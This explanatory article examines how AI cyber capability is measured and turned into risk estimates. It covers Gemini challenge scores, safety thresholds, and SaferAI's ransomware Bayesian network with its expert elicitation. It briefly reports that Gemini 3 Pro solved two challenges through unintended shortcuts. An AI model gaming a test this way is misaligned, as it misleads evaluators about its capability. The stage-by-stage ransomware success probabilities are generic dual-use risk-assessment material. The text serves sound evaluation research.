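Rodriguez and colleagues report only percentages. If each challenge counts towards one skill, the counts in the last column are the only ones that match those percentages and add up to 11 of 50. The counts are so small that one more success would have doubled the rate for exploiting vulnerabilities.

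The model often mistyped commands or invented options, which was especially damaging in tasks with many steps. It also fell back on generic strategies, or got stuck trying small variations of an approach that had already failed. The researchers suggested it did better at staying hidden because those tasks depended less on long sequences of error-free commands. They concluded that AI at that time mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale, and did not give them breakthrough capabilities. They also argued that other evaluators concentrated on exploiting vulnerabilities and neglected stages where AI already showed promise, such as avoiding detection and keeping access to a system.

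However, the formula uses savings, which solve rates don't measure. A model that completes 30% of malware tasks doesn't necessarily make malware 30% cheaper. The saving is smaller if the tasks it fails are the ones that take a human longest. It is larger if the model can get a human most of the way through tasks it can't finish alone, but a test of the model working by itself won't detect this.

The attack stages also do not match the skills tested. Weaponization can involve both writing malware, which had a solve rate of 30%, and developing an exploit, which had a solve rate of 6%. The published results do not show which rate should count for more.

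Rodriguez and colleagues had proposed measurements closer to cost, which would feed into the cost differential score. Evaluators could compare the time the AI takes with the time a human takes, measure how much expertise the user still needs, and check whether the AI can repeat the task against many targets. But the paper contains no such scores and no dollar savings. Besides the solve rates, it has a colour-coded chart, without numbers, of potential cost reductions by stage for six of the seven types of attack.

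Google later estimated something close to the missing quantity. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), researchers reviewed more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years with one or two experts per attack. They estimated the cost of each stage and what proportion of it foreseeable AI could automate. Google uses the estimates to interpret its test results and judge how well its safeguards work. The report does not include the estimates, so outsiders cannot check how Google converts a test score into a cost saving.

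### Later Gemini scores

Scores on the challenges rose quickly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (August 2025) reported that Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, had solved 6 of 8 easy challenges, 17 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones. In November, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. Gemini 3 Pro had used unintended shortcuts in two of the 11, but Google's experts counted these as solved because the shortcuts made the tasks only slightly easier.

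Google acknowledges that the figures are not strictly comparable. The evaluators made a few challenges more realistic, and therefore harder, before the August results. Gemini 3 Pro also had more time per attempt than earlier models, and more tools, including web search.

The number of attempts also changed, and Google counts a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds. The Gemini 2.0 models had between 10 and 30 attempts at each challenge, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 100 and Gemini 3 Pro had 75. A model with a 2% chance of solving a challenge on any one attempt would have an 18% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and a 78% chance in 75. Extra attempts could therefore explain part of the improvement since Gemini 2.0, but not the rise from 6 to 11, because Gemini 3 Pro had fewer attempts than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

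Whether a real attacker could also try 75 times depends on the stage. Attackers do most weaponization on their own computers, where a failed attempt wastes only time and computing power. Inside a victim's network, each failed attempt may alert the defenders. One success in 75 attempts is therefore better evidence of savings in weaponization than in later stages.

By late 2025 the original set was nearly saturated, and Google had commissioned 13 harder challenges from the same company. Each simulates a whole attack. For example, the model might have to gather information, exploit a flaw, explore the network and then exploit a second flaw. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, which Google took as confirmation that the model was still below its critical threshold for cybersecurity.

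That result is stronger evidence about whether AI can complete attacks alone than about how much it lowers their cost. A model that got stuck after completing nine-tenths of every attack would also score 0 out of 13, yet it could save a human attacker most of the work. Google's external testers found that Gemini 3 Pro was faster than humans at some tasks, such as well-defined tool use and simple reverse engineering, but struggled with hard ones. Saving time on routine work lowers the cost of an attack even if the AI never completes one alone.

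Google published less detail in 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) reports that the model had stronger cyber capabilities than Gemini 3 Pro but remained below the critical threshold. It does not give the number of challenges solved. When the evaluators included the cost of running the AI, the model did considerably worse in Deep Think mode than without it. Even with a lot of computing power, Deep Think mode showed no sign of greater capability.

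Any estimate of what AI saves an attacker should subtract the cost of running the model. If a model does $10,000 worth of human work but uses $4,000 of computing power, the attacker saves $6,000. Computing prices can also change quickly, so the saving may grow after a model's release even if its capabilities don't improve.

Google's later announcements mostly feature other tests. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) presented Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a specialised security model, with results on CyberGym, a benchmark based on hundreds of real software vulnerabilities. The Decoder's *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models* reports that Google restricted this model to governments and partners because of the potential risks. For Gemini 4, Google DeepMind lists results on further benchmarks, including SEC-bench Pro and WebExploitBench. None of these results continues the series that began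 with the 50 challenges, so they can't be used to track changes on the same tasks from year to year.

### Bottlenecks in safety thresholds

Google DeepMind once used cost to define its critical level for helping with high-impact cyberattacks. In August 2025, it set that level at an overall reduction in cost or resources of "an order of magnitude or more" (at least tenfold). Magic's threshold uses the same figure.

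A tenfold fall in cost requires an average saving of 90% across the whole attack. On the survey's average cost shares, the cost would fall less than sixfold even if AI made the four most expensive stages free. An AI model could remove the largest bottleneck from most of the 13 attacks and still be far below the threshold.

In September 2025 Google replaced this definition with one based on additional expected harm "at severe scale". The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps this wording and specifies that "additional" means compared with a world without generative AI. The new definition is closer to what matters, since a tenfold fall in cost might lead to many more attacks or to hardly any. But it is harder to test, because besides estimating cost by stage, Google has to judge how many more attacks would follow and how much damage they would do.

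Google sets an alert threshold below the critical level, meant to flag a model if the critical level might be reached before the next assessment. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to cross this threshold for cybersecurity, and Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro also crossed it. When a model crosses it, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response, usually involving extra safeguards. If Google finds that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may instead raise the alert threshold.

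Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High level for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. Automating either whole attacks or work on vulnerabilities counts. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, the first under the current version of the framework, reports that neither model reached that level.

A model could meet OpenAI's definition of High well before it cut the cost of an attack tenfold. One that fully automated weaponization, including the search for flaws, would probably qualify, but on Google's survey figures it would reduce the average cost of an attack by about 36%. OpenAI's approach makes sense if the bottleneck is a skill that most attackers lack, because automation would then open the attack to people who could neither carry it out themselves nor afford to hire someone who could. The approach may overstate the effect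 of automation if the bottleneck is only an expense that attackers already pay.

Amazon's threshold concerns the same stage but specifies the user's skill level. It covers a model that would let a moderately skilled person, with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. Amazon proposes to measure this with controlled trials that compare a group with access to the model to a group without it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Amazon only partial credit because it does not specify how large the difference between the groups must be.

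The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to specify which tools, skills and resources an attack requires, and how much of these different attackers have, from novices to state-backed groups. These differences mean that the same stage can be a bottleneck for one attacker and not for another. An intelligence service with a stock of unused exploits gains little from an AI model that writes new ones, but it might gain a great deal from one that sorts through stolen documents. The bottleneck also depends on the kind of attack. It is exploit development in GovAI's model of computer worms and coordination in GovAI's study of the American power grid.

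## How an attack is turned into a Bayesian network

Google DeepMind's survey estimated the cost of each stage of an attack. SaferAI's nine networks instead use the probability that the attacker succeeds at each stage. Murray and colleagues prefer probability because cost combines money, time and knowledge, which are hard to convert into one unit, and because probability also suits other kinds of AI risk. The two measures can identify different bottlenecks, since a stage may take months of work and still almost always succeed.

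### From test results to annual losses

In the network for ransomware against small firms, the arrows start from two variables that describe an AI model's test results. One is the hardest Cybench task the model can solve. The other is the hardest task it can solve in BountyBench, a benchmark of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. Arrows run from these two variables to ten others:

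- BountyBench affects the number of gangs, the attempts per gang, and the chances of getting into the firm's network, running malicious code there and gaining administrator rights.
- Cybench affects the chances of spreading to other machines, encrypting the data and getting the ransom paid, as well as the size of the ransom and the firm's recovery costs.

A user who knows what an AI model can do enters its two test results. A user who is unsure can spread the probability over several tasks. The test results determine a range of values for each of the ten variables, and the rest is arithmetic:

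*expected annual loss = gangs × attempts per gang × probability of success × (recovery cost + chance of payment × ransom)*

No arrows connect the four risk factors to one another. If AI doubled the gangs' success rate, ransomware would become more profitable and more criminals would probably take it up, but the network does not calculate this effect. Experts have to account for it when they estimate the number of gangs. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model this link.

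Experts could instead estimate the total loss directly, which would let them take such effects into account. In a discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment* on the forum LessWrong, a member of the team replies that a single total would not show what drives the risk or where experts disagree.

### Why SaferAI rejected detailed attack trees

Security engineers often describe attacks with an attack tree. The attacker's goal is at the top, and the branches below it are the different ways to reach it, each broken into smaller steps. To build one for small firms, the modellers would have had to specify one computer network and treat it as typical of all small firms.

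Murray and colleagues rejected this for three reasons. AI may help attackers in different ways on different networks, which a single example would not capture. Data about particular setups are scarce. Experts would also have to supply many estimates. An event that depends on five earlier yes-or-no events needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination of outcomes, and the experts would have to give all 32 again for each level of AI capability.

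Finer detail makes each question more specific and makes it easier to match a step with a benchmark that tests the same skill, but it can also make the estimates worse. An expert judging whether a state's hackers can break into a company can draw on the record of past break-ins without knowing how each one happened. If the expert has to go through the methods one by one, the list will probably leave some out. Different experts may also imagine different methods, so that their combined estimates don't describe any attack that could really happen.

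SaferAI builds its networks mainly from MITRE's 14 tactics. It splits a tactic into techniques only if the techniques are essential, AI helps with them to different degrees, and the attacker's methods are reasonably well known. It leaves a tactic whole if it nearly always succeeds, since splitting it would hardly change the result. When the attacker is one of the most capable states, SaferAI usually treats initial access as one step because these attackers' methods are often secret and vary widely.

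### Tactics that drop out of the calculation

A tactic counts as a step only if failing at it would clearly make the whole attack fail. This rule excludes three of the 14 tactics from the small-firm ransomware model. Persistence, which means keeping access after a restart or password change, is optional because many gangs now finish within a day. Defence evasion matters throughout the attack, so the modellers include it in the probabilities of the other steps. They leave out stealing login details because it overlaps with gaining administrator rights.

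Two more tactics, reconnaissance and resource development (preparing tools and infrastructure), have a success probability of 100%. A gang that finds no vulnerable firm or has no working tools never starts an attack, so its failure lowers the number of attempts instead. How well a gang prepares also affects its chances at later steps. For instance, better-disguised malware is more likely to run undetected.

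These two tactics roughly match the stages that accounted for more than half of an average attack's cost in Google DeepMind's survey. The survey is consistent with the model, because expensive preparation can still be almost certain to succeed. But SaferAI's network has no variable for the saving if AI makes preparation much cheaper, so the experts have to translate it into more gangs, more attempts or higher chances of success at later stages, and they may overlook part of it.

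### Combining techniques

When the modellers split a tactic into techniques, they combine the techniques' success probabilities by one of three rules. The table shows each rule for two techniques with success probabilities *p* and *q*, and the last column gives the result when *p* is 60% and *q* is 50%.

| Rule | When it applies | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | The attacker needs both techniques | *p × q* | 30% |
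| OR | Either is enough, and the attacker can try both | *p + q − p × q* | 80% |
| CHOICE | Either is enough, but the attacker can try only one | *w × p + (1 − w) × q* | 55% if half choose each |

With more than two techniques, AND multiplies all the probabilities. OR multiplies the chances of failure and subtracts the result from 1:

*P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)*

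CHOICE applies when, for example, a spy could send data out over the network or have an insider carry it out, but would risk exposure by trying both. Murray and colleagues describe this rule only in words, and the formula in the table is a natural way to write it, with *w* as the share of attackers who choose the first technique. If attackers always knew which technique was better, the result would be 60% instead of 55%.

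The OR formula assumes that the techniques succeed or fail independently. Suppose that half of all firms are so well defended that neither technique works, while both always work against the other half. Each technique then has a 50% chance of success, and the formula gives 75% for at least one success. The true figure is 50%, because an attacker who fails with one technique will also fail with the other.

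The rules also leave out routes that nobody listed. Modellers often add a small probability, called a leak term, for these routes. SaferAI set it to zero for simplicity, which makes the estimated chance of success somewhat too low.

### The chance of getting through every step

For an attack with three steps, the rules of probability give:

*P(1, 2 and 3) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2)*

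This holds for any three events in any order. Murray and colleagues shorten it by asking experts for the chance of each step given success at the step just before it:

*P(1, 2 and 3) ≈ P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 2)*

They treat the two versions as equivalent because the whole attack fails if any step fails, but that reason is not sufficient. The versions agree if nobody can succeed at step 2 without having succeeded at step 1, because "given 2" then already means "given 1 and 2". For example, a gang that runs malicious code on a firm's computers must already have got in. The versions also agree if, once step 2 has succeeded, the outcome of step 1 does not affect the chance of step 3.

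The shortcut can fail when one step can succeed without another. Suppose half of all firms monitor their systems poorly, and a gang can steal data unnoticed and encrypt files in time only at these firms. Between those two steps it has to find the backups, which it manages at half of the poorly monitored firms and half of the well-monitored ones. The gang therefore completes all three steps at half of the poorly monitored firms, or 25% of all firms. The shortcut multiplies 50% by 50% by 50% and gets 12.5%, because finding the backups provides no information about how well a firm monitors its systems.

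The shortcut can also give a probability that is too high. If stealing the data always set off an alarm that prevented encryption, the gang could never do both, but the shortcut could still give 12.5%.

Some steps in the ransomware model can succeed without others. Murray and colleagues mention attackers who encrypt a firm's data without having stolen any. But this problem may have little effect on their baseline figures. In explaining their estimate for collecting data, for example, they assume the gang already has administrator rights, which it gained three steps earlier. In such cases they seem to have taken all the earlier steps into account, as the full formula requires.

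Both formulas require nine probabilities for nine steps, so the shortcut doesn't reduce the number of estimates. SaferAI could avoid the problem by asking experts to estimate each step's probability assuming that every earlier step had succeeded.

A defender can't use the network to answer some other questions, such as how likely it is that a gang stole data if it failed to encrypt any. For that, the modellers would need the probabilities of partly successful attacks. Murray and colleagues accept this limit because they want only the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

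### How many gangs and how many attempts

The baseline of the small-firm ransomware model shows where the numbers come from. Murray and colleagues start with the affiliates of eight ransomware operations, assuming 150 affiliates for each of the three largest and 50 for each of the other five. They then narrow the total down:

| Filter | Share kept | Groups left |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates of the eight operations | | 700 |
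| Have about ten members | about a third | 200 |
| Attack firms of this size | 40% | 80 |
| Both steal and encrypt data | 40% | 32 |
| Get in through a software flaw | 29% | about 10 |

The result is 10 gangs, with a range from 1 to 40. Like the other ranges in the baseline, this one runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so the modellers think there is a 10% chance that the true value lies outside it.

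Some of the inputs are questionable. Murray and colleagues estimate that about 80 ransomware operations exist but count the affiliates of only eight. The 40% share of gangs that both steal and encrypt data comes from one of several conflicting sources. Other reports find data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases, though those cases may include attacks by gangs that only steal data. If the true share were 80%, the estimate would double to about 19 gangs.

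The number of attempts per gang depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. One source counts 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, which would mean about 160,000 that year for each of roughly 3,000 affiliates. Murray and colleagues count an attempt only when a gang tries to exploit a flaw it has found at a particular firm. They found no direct data on such attempts, so they made three indirect estimates.

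The lowest estimate, 150 attempts a year, is based on the time the gang has available. Murray and colleagues assume that half of all attacks fail after one day of work, a quarter fail after five days, and a quarter take ten days and may succeed. That averages 4.25 days, which they round up to five. If six of the ten members work on attacks, the gang could make six attempts a week. They halve this because people have to wait for one another and a small gang would struggle to manage so many attacks. Three a week comes to about 150 a year.

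Murray and colleagues estimate from past attacks that a gang of ten makes 350 attempts a year. They assume that each person carries out three or four successful attacks a year and that about 10% of attempts succeed, which works out to about 35 attempts per person.

The figure of 400 comes from assuming that a gang needs one ransom payment a month to stay motivated. If 10% of its attacks succeed and 30% of the victims of successful attacks pay, it needs 12 ÷ (0.1 × 0.3) = 400 attempts a year.

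They choose 200, with a range from 75 to 500, because they most trust the estimate based on working time. But 200 is above the 150 they describe as a realistic limit on what the gang can do.

The estimate of 350 attempts a year has a further problem. LockBit had about 2,500 victims over four years and about 190 affiliates, or roughly three victims per affiliate per year. Murray and colleagues treat this as a figure per person, although they assume elsewhere that 700 affiliates contain about 3,000 people, or about four each. With four people per affiliate, a gang of ten would have about eight successes a year and need only about 80 attempts. Two convicted LockBit affiliates each carried out at least 12 attacks in two or three years, which supports the estimate of 350, but they may not be typical.

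The estimates of 350 and 400 also depend on a success rate of 10%. With the finished model's rate of 6.4%, they would rise to about 550 and 625.

### The chance of success

The modellers estimated the following chances for the nine remaining tactics:

| Tactic | Most likely | Range | What may stop the gang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access: gets into the network | 60% | 25–90% | An unreliable exploit or a firewall |
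| Execution: runs malicious code | 50% | 20–90% | Security software |
| Privilege escalation: gains administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% | Extra login checks, which about a third of medium-sized firms use |
| Discovery: finds important data and systems | 85% | 70–95% | Monitoring inside the network |
| Lateral movement: spreads to other machines | 65% | 50–80% | Separate systems, especially for backups |
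| Collection: gathers the data | 90% | 75–95% | Data that the firm has encrypted |
| Command and control: directs the attack remotely | 90% | 80–100% | Limits on outgoing traffic, which few small firms have |
| Exfiltration: gets the data out | 85% | 70–90% | Alerts about large transfers |
| Impact: encrypts the firm's data | 80% | 60–90% | Working backups |

Multiplied together, the most likely values give a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds:

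*0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.064*

Gangs are most likely to fail at four steps, which are initial access, execution, privilege escalation and lateral movement. If these were the only steps, about 14% of attempts would succeed, and the other five steps cut this by roughly half. The estimates for the first three of these four steps are also among the least certain. Murray and colleagues chose wide ranges for all three, and they found no statistics, for example, on how often exploits of the relevant kind succeed.

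To save the experts' time, SaferAI did not ask them how AI would change any step with a baseline chance of success of at least 85%. This excluded discovery, collection, command and control, and exfiltration. Each of these steps has little room for improvement, but together they account for the failure of about 41% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. An AI model that made success certain at all four would raise the overall chance of a successful attack from 6.4% to about 11%, even if it didn't help with any other step.

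### Damage and the annual total

A successful attack costs the victim $815,000 on average. Recovery, including lost business and staff time, accounts for $650,000 of this (range $300,000 to $1.5 million). Ransom accounts for the other $165,000 (range $50,000 to $400,000), assuming that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000 each.

The $550,000 is a rough estimate. A survey by the security company Sophos put the average payment by firms of this size at $106,000. Murray and colleagues treat this figure as a median, the middle value when payments are ranked. A few very large ransoms can raise the mean far above the median. They multiply $106,000 by five because the mean ransom demand in an earlier Sophos survey was about five times the median.

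With all the factors in place, the baseline is:

*10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year*

That means 2,000 attempts, 128 successful attacks and about 38 ransom payments. If the damage per successful attack is not rounded down to $0.8 million, the total is $104 million, about $83 million of it in recovery costs and $21 million in ransoms.

The result is sensitive to which gangs are counted. Most of the 200 ten-person groups choose other victims or use other methods, so they do not belong in this scenario. Counting all 200 and using the early 10% success rate would give 4,000 successful attacks a year and more than $3 billion in damage.

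Changing one factor at a time shows how uncertain the total is. Varying the number of gangs over its full range moves the annual loss from about $10 million to $410 million. Varying the number of attempts moves it from $38 million to $256 million. The calculation also multiplies the most likely values of the factors, which generally does not give the average loss. SaferAI uses Monte Carlo simulation to estimate the average.

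Murray and colleagues checked whether the gangs' implied income was plausible. Each gang would receive about $2.1 million a year, or $210,000 per member before costs. If all of the roughly 3,000 affiliates earned that much each, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million, reasonably close to the $813 million that the analysis company Chainalysis recorded for 2024. However, the figure of 3,000 is their own estimate, and the comparison covers only ransoms, which make up a fifth of the total loss.

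The finished model also conflicts with one of its inputs. In the model, each gang receives about four ransoms a year, but the estimate of 400 attempts assumed that a gang needed twelve to stay motivated.

One cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline model, and the modellers usually accepted the suggested changes. To test this process, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the 12 probabilities in one review, along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three, which shows that he was not simply approving whatever he received, though the test involved only one person. The researchers acknowledge that reviewers may still stay close to a plausible number once they have seen it.

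### The costs of a simple structure

The networks treat every step as a complete success or a complete failure. In the ransomware model, attackers steal the data but fail to encrypt it in about 1.6% of attempts, or 32 a year. These attacks add nothing to the estimated loss, even though the gang can still threaten to publish the data and the firm still has to deal with the breach. The ransomware group Cl0p, once known for double extortion, now mostly steals data without encrypting it. If other gangs do the same, a model that requires both theft and encryption will cover a shrinking share of attacks.

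Partial success can also affect later steps. A gang that gets in but leaves traces has completed initial access, though defenders are now more likely to catch it. The network represents this gang the same way as one that got in unnoticed.

Each network also describes only one path through the attack. Suppose a gang had a second, independent way into the firm that also worked 60% of the time. Under the OR rule, its chance of getting in would rise from 60% to 84%, and its chance of completing the attack would rise from 6.4% to about 9%. Treating the two routes as separate attacks would give 12.4%, which is too high because both routes depend on the same later steps. Murray and colleagues explain how to combine paths that share steps, but the SaferAI cyber models don't do this.

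Attackers often repeat a tactic, and experts have to give one probability that covers all the repetitions. For example, a gang may have to move between machines three times to reach a firm's backups. If each move independently has an 87% chance of succeeding, the gang completes all three about 66% of the time. If it can reuse the method that worked the first time, the later moves are almost certain to succeed and the overall chance stays close to 87%. Two experts who agree about a single move could therefore give quite different answers, because they also have to judge how many moves the attack needs and how much each success helps with the next.

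Some steps affect many victims at once. A criminal who steals login details may prepare one email campaign and send it to thousands of people, while each infection affects a single firm. Here, Murray and colleagues set the chance that the preparation succeeds to 100% and calculate the chance of a successful attack separately for each target. If AI improves the campaign, the experts have to reflect that by raising the chances of success at later steps.

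Criminals also divide the work. In the small-firm scenario, the larger operation that supplies the gang's ransomware may also negotiate with the victim and launder the money, in return for about 20% of the ransom. If AI helped that operation write better malware, every gang it supplies would benefit. The network has no variable for the supplier, so experts would have to include this effect in their estimates for each gang.

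Murray and colleagues suggest linking the model of stolen login details to the ransomware model. The number of working logins sold would then help determine the number of ransomware attempts, and a buyer with a working login would not need to exploit a flaw. If initial access became certain and nothing else changed, the buyer's chance of success would be about 10.7% instead of 6.4%. The modellers would also have to remove ransomware losses from the login model to avoid counting the same damage twice.

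## From benchmark scores to estimates of attacks

Every arrow that leaves a test result in SaferAI's networks needs numbers, such as how many ransomware gangs will be active, and how often they will get into a firm's network, if an AI model can solve a certain hacking exercise. No data set contains these numbers, so SaferAI asked for estimates from cybersecurity experts and, for most scenarios, from language models in the role of experts.

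### A pilot with one benchmark and one step

SaferAI first tried the idea on a single step of one attack. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes criminals who break into a large American company by sending carefully targeted emails and then need working malware. Professional forecasters had estimated that the group would have a 25% chance of succeeding at the malware step without AI. The researchers chose this step because writing malware draws on coding skill, for which tests already existed.

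The study used five Cybench tasks that had more to do with attack than defence. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each task, and for these five the times ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of creating the malware, assuming it was the hardest task the group's AI model could solve. They had 15 minutes per task and spent the first half reading and estimating alone. They then discussed one another's figures for five minutes and revised their own.

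Of the 20 experts invited, nine attended and seven stayed to the end. The researchers discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood the question, which left five complete sets. These five experts estimated that the AI models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model that saturated Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The second range applies to a model slightly short of full saturation, because the experts did not see the four hardest Cybench tasks, one of which took the fastest team 24 hours.

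That range is wide mainly because the experts worked in two groups, which had the same information about what the AI could do but disagreed about how much it would help criminals. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so an AI model that solves hard technical problems would help them a great deal. Group B replied that real malware development involves many connected problems, while a capture-the-flag task isolates one, and that few criminals know how to use an AI model well.

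Discussion seems to have widened the gap between the two groups. On the fourth task, the three remaining members of Group A first answered 55%, 40% and 60%, and after talking they answered 60%, 55% and 60%. The two in Group B moved from 35% and 32% to 33% each. The difference between the group averages grew from about 18 percentage points to 25. If the organisers had split the experts differently, some might have given quite different final answers.

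The experts also asked how well defended the company was, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI model could solve the task every time or only once. Some felt pressure to raise their estimate with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. The later study gave experts more time and a stricter definition of solving a task, but kept the basic question.

### How SaferAI chose its benchmarks

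For the nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues looked at 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and kept two, Cybench and BountyBench. They wanted benchmarks that met five conditions:

- The best AI models still scored well below the maximum.
- Other researchers used the benchmark and trusted it.
- The tasks resembled steps in a real attack.
- The scoring was fixed, with no AI model as the judge.
- The tasks could go in order from easiest to hardest.

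Most of the 24 failed because they consisted of multiple-choice questions or relied on an AI judge. When the judge is updated, old and new scores are hard to compare.

Other kinds of evidence come closer to real attacks. In an uplift study, for instance, people attempt a task with and without AI, and researchers compare the results. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues rejected such studies as the main input because they are expensive and describe only the AI model tested, which is soon replaced by a newer one. Reports of real incidents involving AI were too scarce. A benchmark, by contrast, is cheap to run on every new model, and experts can use it to describe a model that doesn't exist yet.

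BountyBench tests three skills on real software: detecting, exploiting and repairing flaws. The 12.5% that SaferAI treats as the state of the art is the detection score of a coding agent running on OpenAI's o3 model. According to the leaderboard data in *Scalable Delphi*, the same agent exploited 47.5% of the flaws and repaired 90%. The detection score therefore greatly understates how much the agent would help a criminal who already knows about a flaw and only needs an exploit.

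### Ranking tasks by difficulty

Cybench measures a task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. This measure is rough, because a task may take long because it is tedious rather than difficult. Several experts in the pilot suspected this of the third task, in which the AI has to get a forbidden command past a filter. A task's difficulty for people may also differ from its difficulty for AI.

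BountyBench has no such measure, and the size of the reward for finding a flaw tracked difficulty too poorly to be a substitute. SaferAI instead had a language model rank the tasks in four ways: by scoring each task's difficulty, by estimating how long a person would need, by repeatedly removing the easiest remaining task, and by repeatedly removing the hardest.

The researchers merged the four lists by Borda count, a voting method that gives points for each position. If the easiest of 40 tasks gets 1 point and the hardest gets 40, a task placed 30th, 34th, 28th and 36th gets 128 points and ranks as harder than one with 120. Averaging the lists removes some random error, but a language model may misplace the same task in all four. As a check, a cybersecurity expert independently ranked some of the tasks.

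The researchers took five tasks at roughly equal intervals from each ranked list, and swapped a task for its neighbour if the neighbour required a skill that the others didn't. These five tasks are the capability levels in the network.

### Why one task stands for a whole AI model

An AI model either solves or fails each of 40 tasks, so there are more than a trillion possible combinations of results. No expert could estimate the number of ransomware gangs for each one. If a model that solves one task can also solve every easier one, only 41 levels are possible, from none solved to all 40, and the hardest task solved identifies the model's level. Estimates at five of these levels are enough to draw a rough curve of the number of gangs.

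Murray and colleagues ask experts to treat a benchmark task as a sign of an AI model's general ability. They tell experts that a model can solve a task if it succeeds in more than nine attempts out of ten, and that such a model also solves the easier tasks and usually fails at harder ones. Experts then consider what else the model could probably do. For example, an expert who sees a cryptography puzzle should consider how a model capable of solving it would help with ransomware, even if no gang ever needs to solve that puzzle.

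An AI model may solve a hard task and fail an easier one, so SaferAI has to approximate when it converts a score into a difficulty level. It treated Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 55% on Cybench as equivalent to solving every task up to one called Labyrinth Linguist.

A second weakness of the conversion is that it can overstate a model's capability. The network's input is the hardest task that an AI model completes in a single attempt, whereas the experts imagined a model that succeeds more than nine times in ten. A model that succeeds at a task only half the time could pass on that one attempt and be matched with estimates meant for a more reliable model.

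### One estimate from question to distribution

To estimate the size of the ransom in the small-firm scenario, an expert first reads the baseline, an average of $550,000 among victims who pay, and the evidence for it. The expert then looks at the easiest of five Cybench tasks and estimates the average ransom if that is the hardest task the gang's AI model can solve. They give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, a percentage for how confident they are that the truth lies between the two bounds, and a short reason. Then they do the same for the next task.

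The experts chose their own bounds and then rated them, a method meant to reduce the overconfidence that is common when researchers ask directly for a 90% range. In the first round, the median best guess rose from $550,000 for the two easiest tasks to $578,000, $632,000 and, for the hardest, $750,000. So the experts thought that even an AI model that saturated Cybench would raise ransoms by only about a third.

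The network needs a full range of probabilities, so the researchers fit a curve to each expert's answers. For chances of success, they use a beta distribution, which can lean either way and always stays between 0 and 100%. For quantities such as ransoms they use a related curve, the PERT distribution, whose average is:

*average = (lowest possible + 4 × most likely + highest possible) ÷ 6*

Suppose an expert's best guess for a ransom is $600,000, and they are nearly 90% confident that it would fall between $400,000 and $1.2 million. A curve with outer limits of $300,000 and $1.8 million fits these answers, and its average is $750,000. The average is higher than the best guess because the ransom could exceed $600,000 by much more than it could fall below it. A calculation that used only the best guess would therefore underestimate the average ransom.

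For each simulated year of attacks, the computer picks one expert at random and takes every value from that expert's curves. This preserves correlations between the experts' estimates of different factors. Suppose one expert expects 20 gangs with a 10% chance of success per attempt, and another expects 40 gangs with a 20% chance. If each gang makes one attempt, the first expert predicts 2 successful attacks and the second 8, an average of 5. Averaging the gangs and the chances separately would give 30 gangs at 15%, or 4.5. Over ten factors the difference can become large. The results also spread more widely, because an expert who is optimistic about AI on one factor can be optimistic on all of them.

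### Nine experts and one scenario

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the full Delphi study, and nine took part. All nine worked on the scenario of ransomware against small firms. It has ten factors that depend on AI, each with five capability levels, so each expert made 50 estimates per round. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, two bounds and a confidence level, for a total of 200 numbers per expert.

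The experts made both rounds of estimates in their own time and met online in between. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, led the discussion and questioned the experts' reasons. The experts did not have to agree. One scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both cybersecurity and AI, and SaferAI could not repeat that nine times.

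The nine participants were a convenience sample, chosen from people with a track record in the field or in similar studies. Most people approached declined. If those who worry about AI were more willing to commit several weeks, the estimates may be too high, but the published results don't show whether this happened.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, partly because a 60% chance of success can only rise to 100%, whereas the number of gangs could double or grow a hundredfold. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the tasks got harder. They knew roughly how the AI models of 2025 were helping criminals, but they had to imagine the effects of a model that solved every task.

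Some answers were odd. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, which would mean that AI hinders attackers, but the expert may have overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for all five tasks.

The researchers also checked whether experts were less sure of their estimates when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the width of the expert's ranges and the distance of the expert's best guesses from the group's average. The correlations varied from 0.08, almost no relationship, to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts were therefore about as confident when they disagreed with the group as when they agreed with it. They could have been overconfident, but they could also have been right.

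Estimates rose more steeply with BountyBench tasks than with Cybench tasks, perhaps because experts found flaws in real software more informative than puzzles, or because the five BountyBench tasks covered a wider range of difficulty. The study can't separate the two explanations.

### Language models in place of experts

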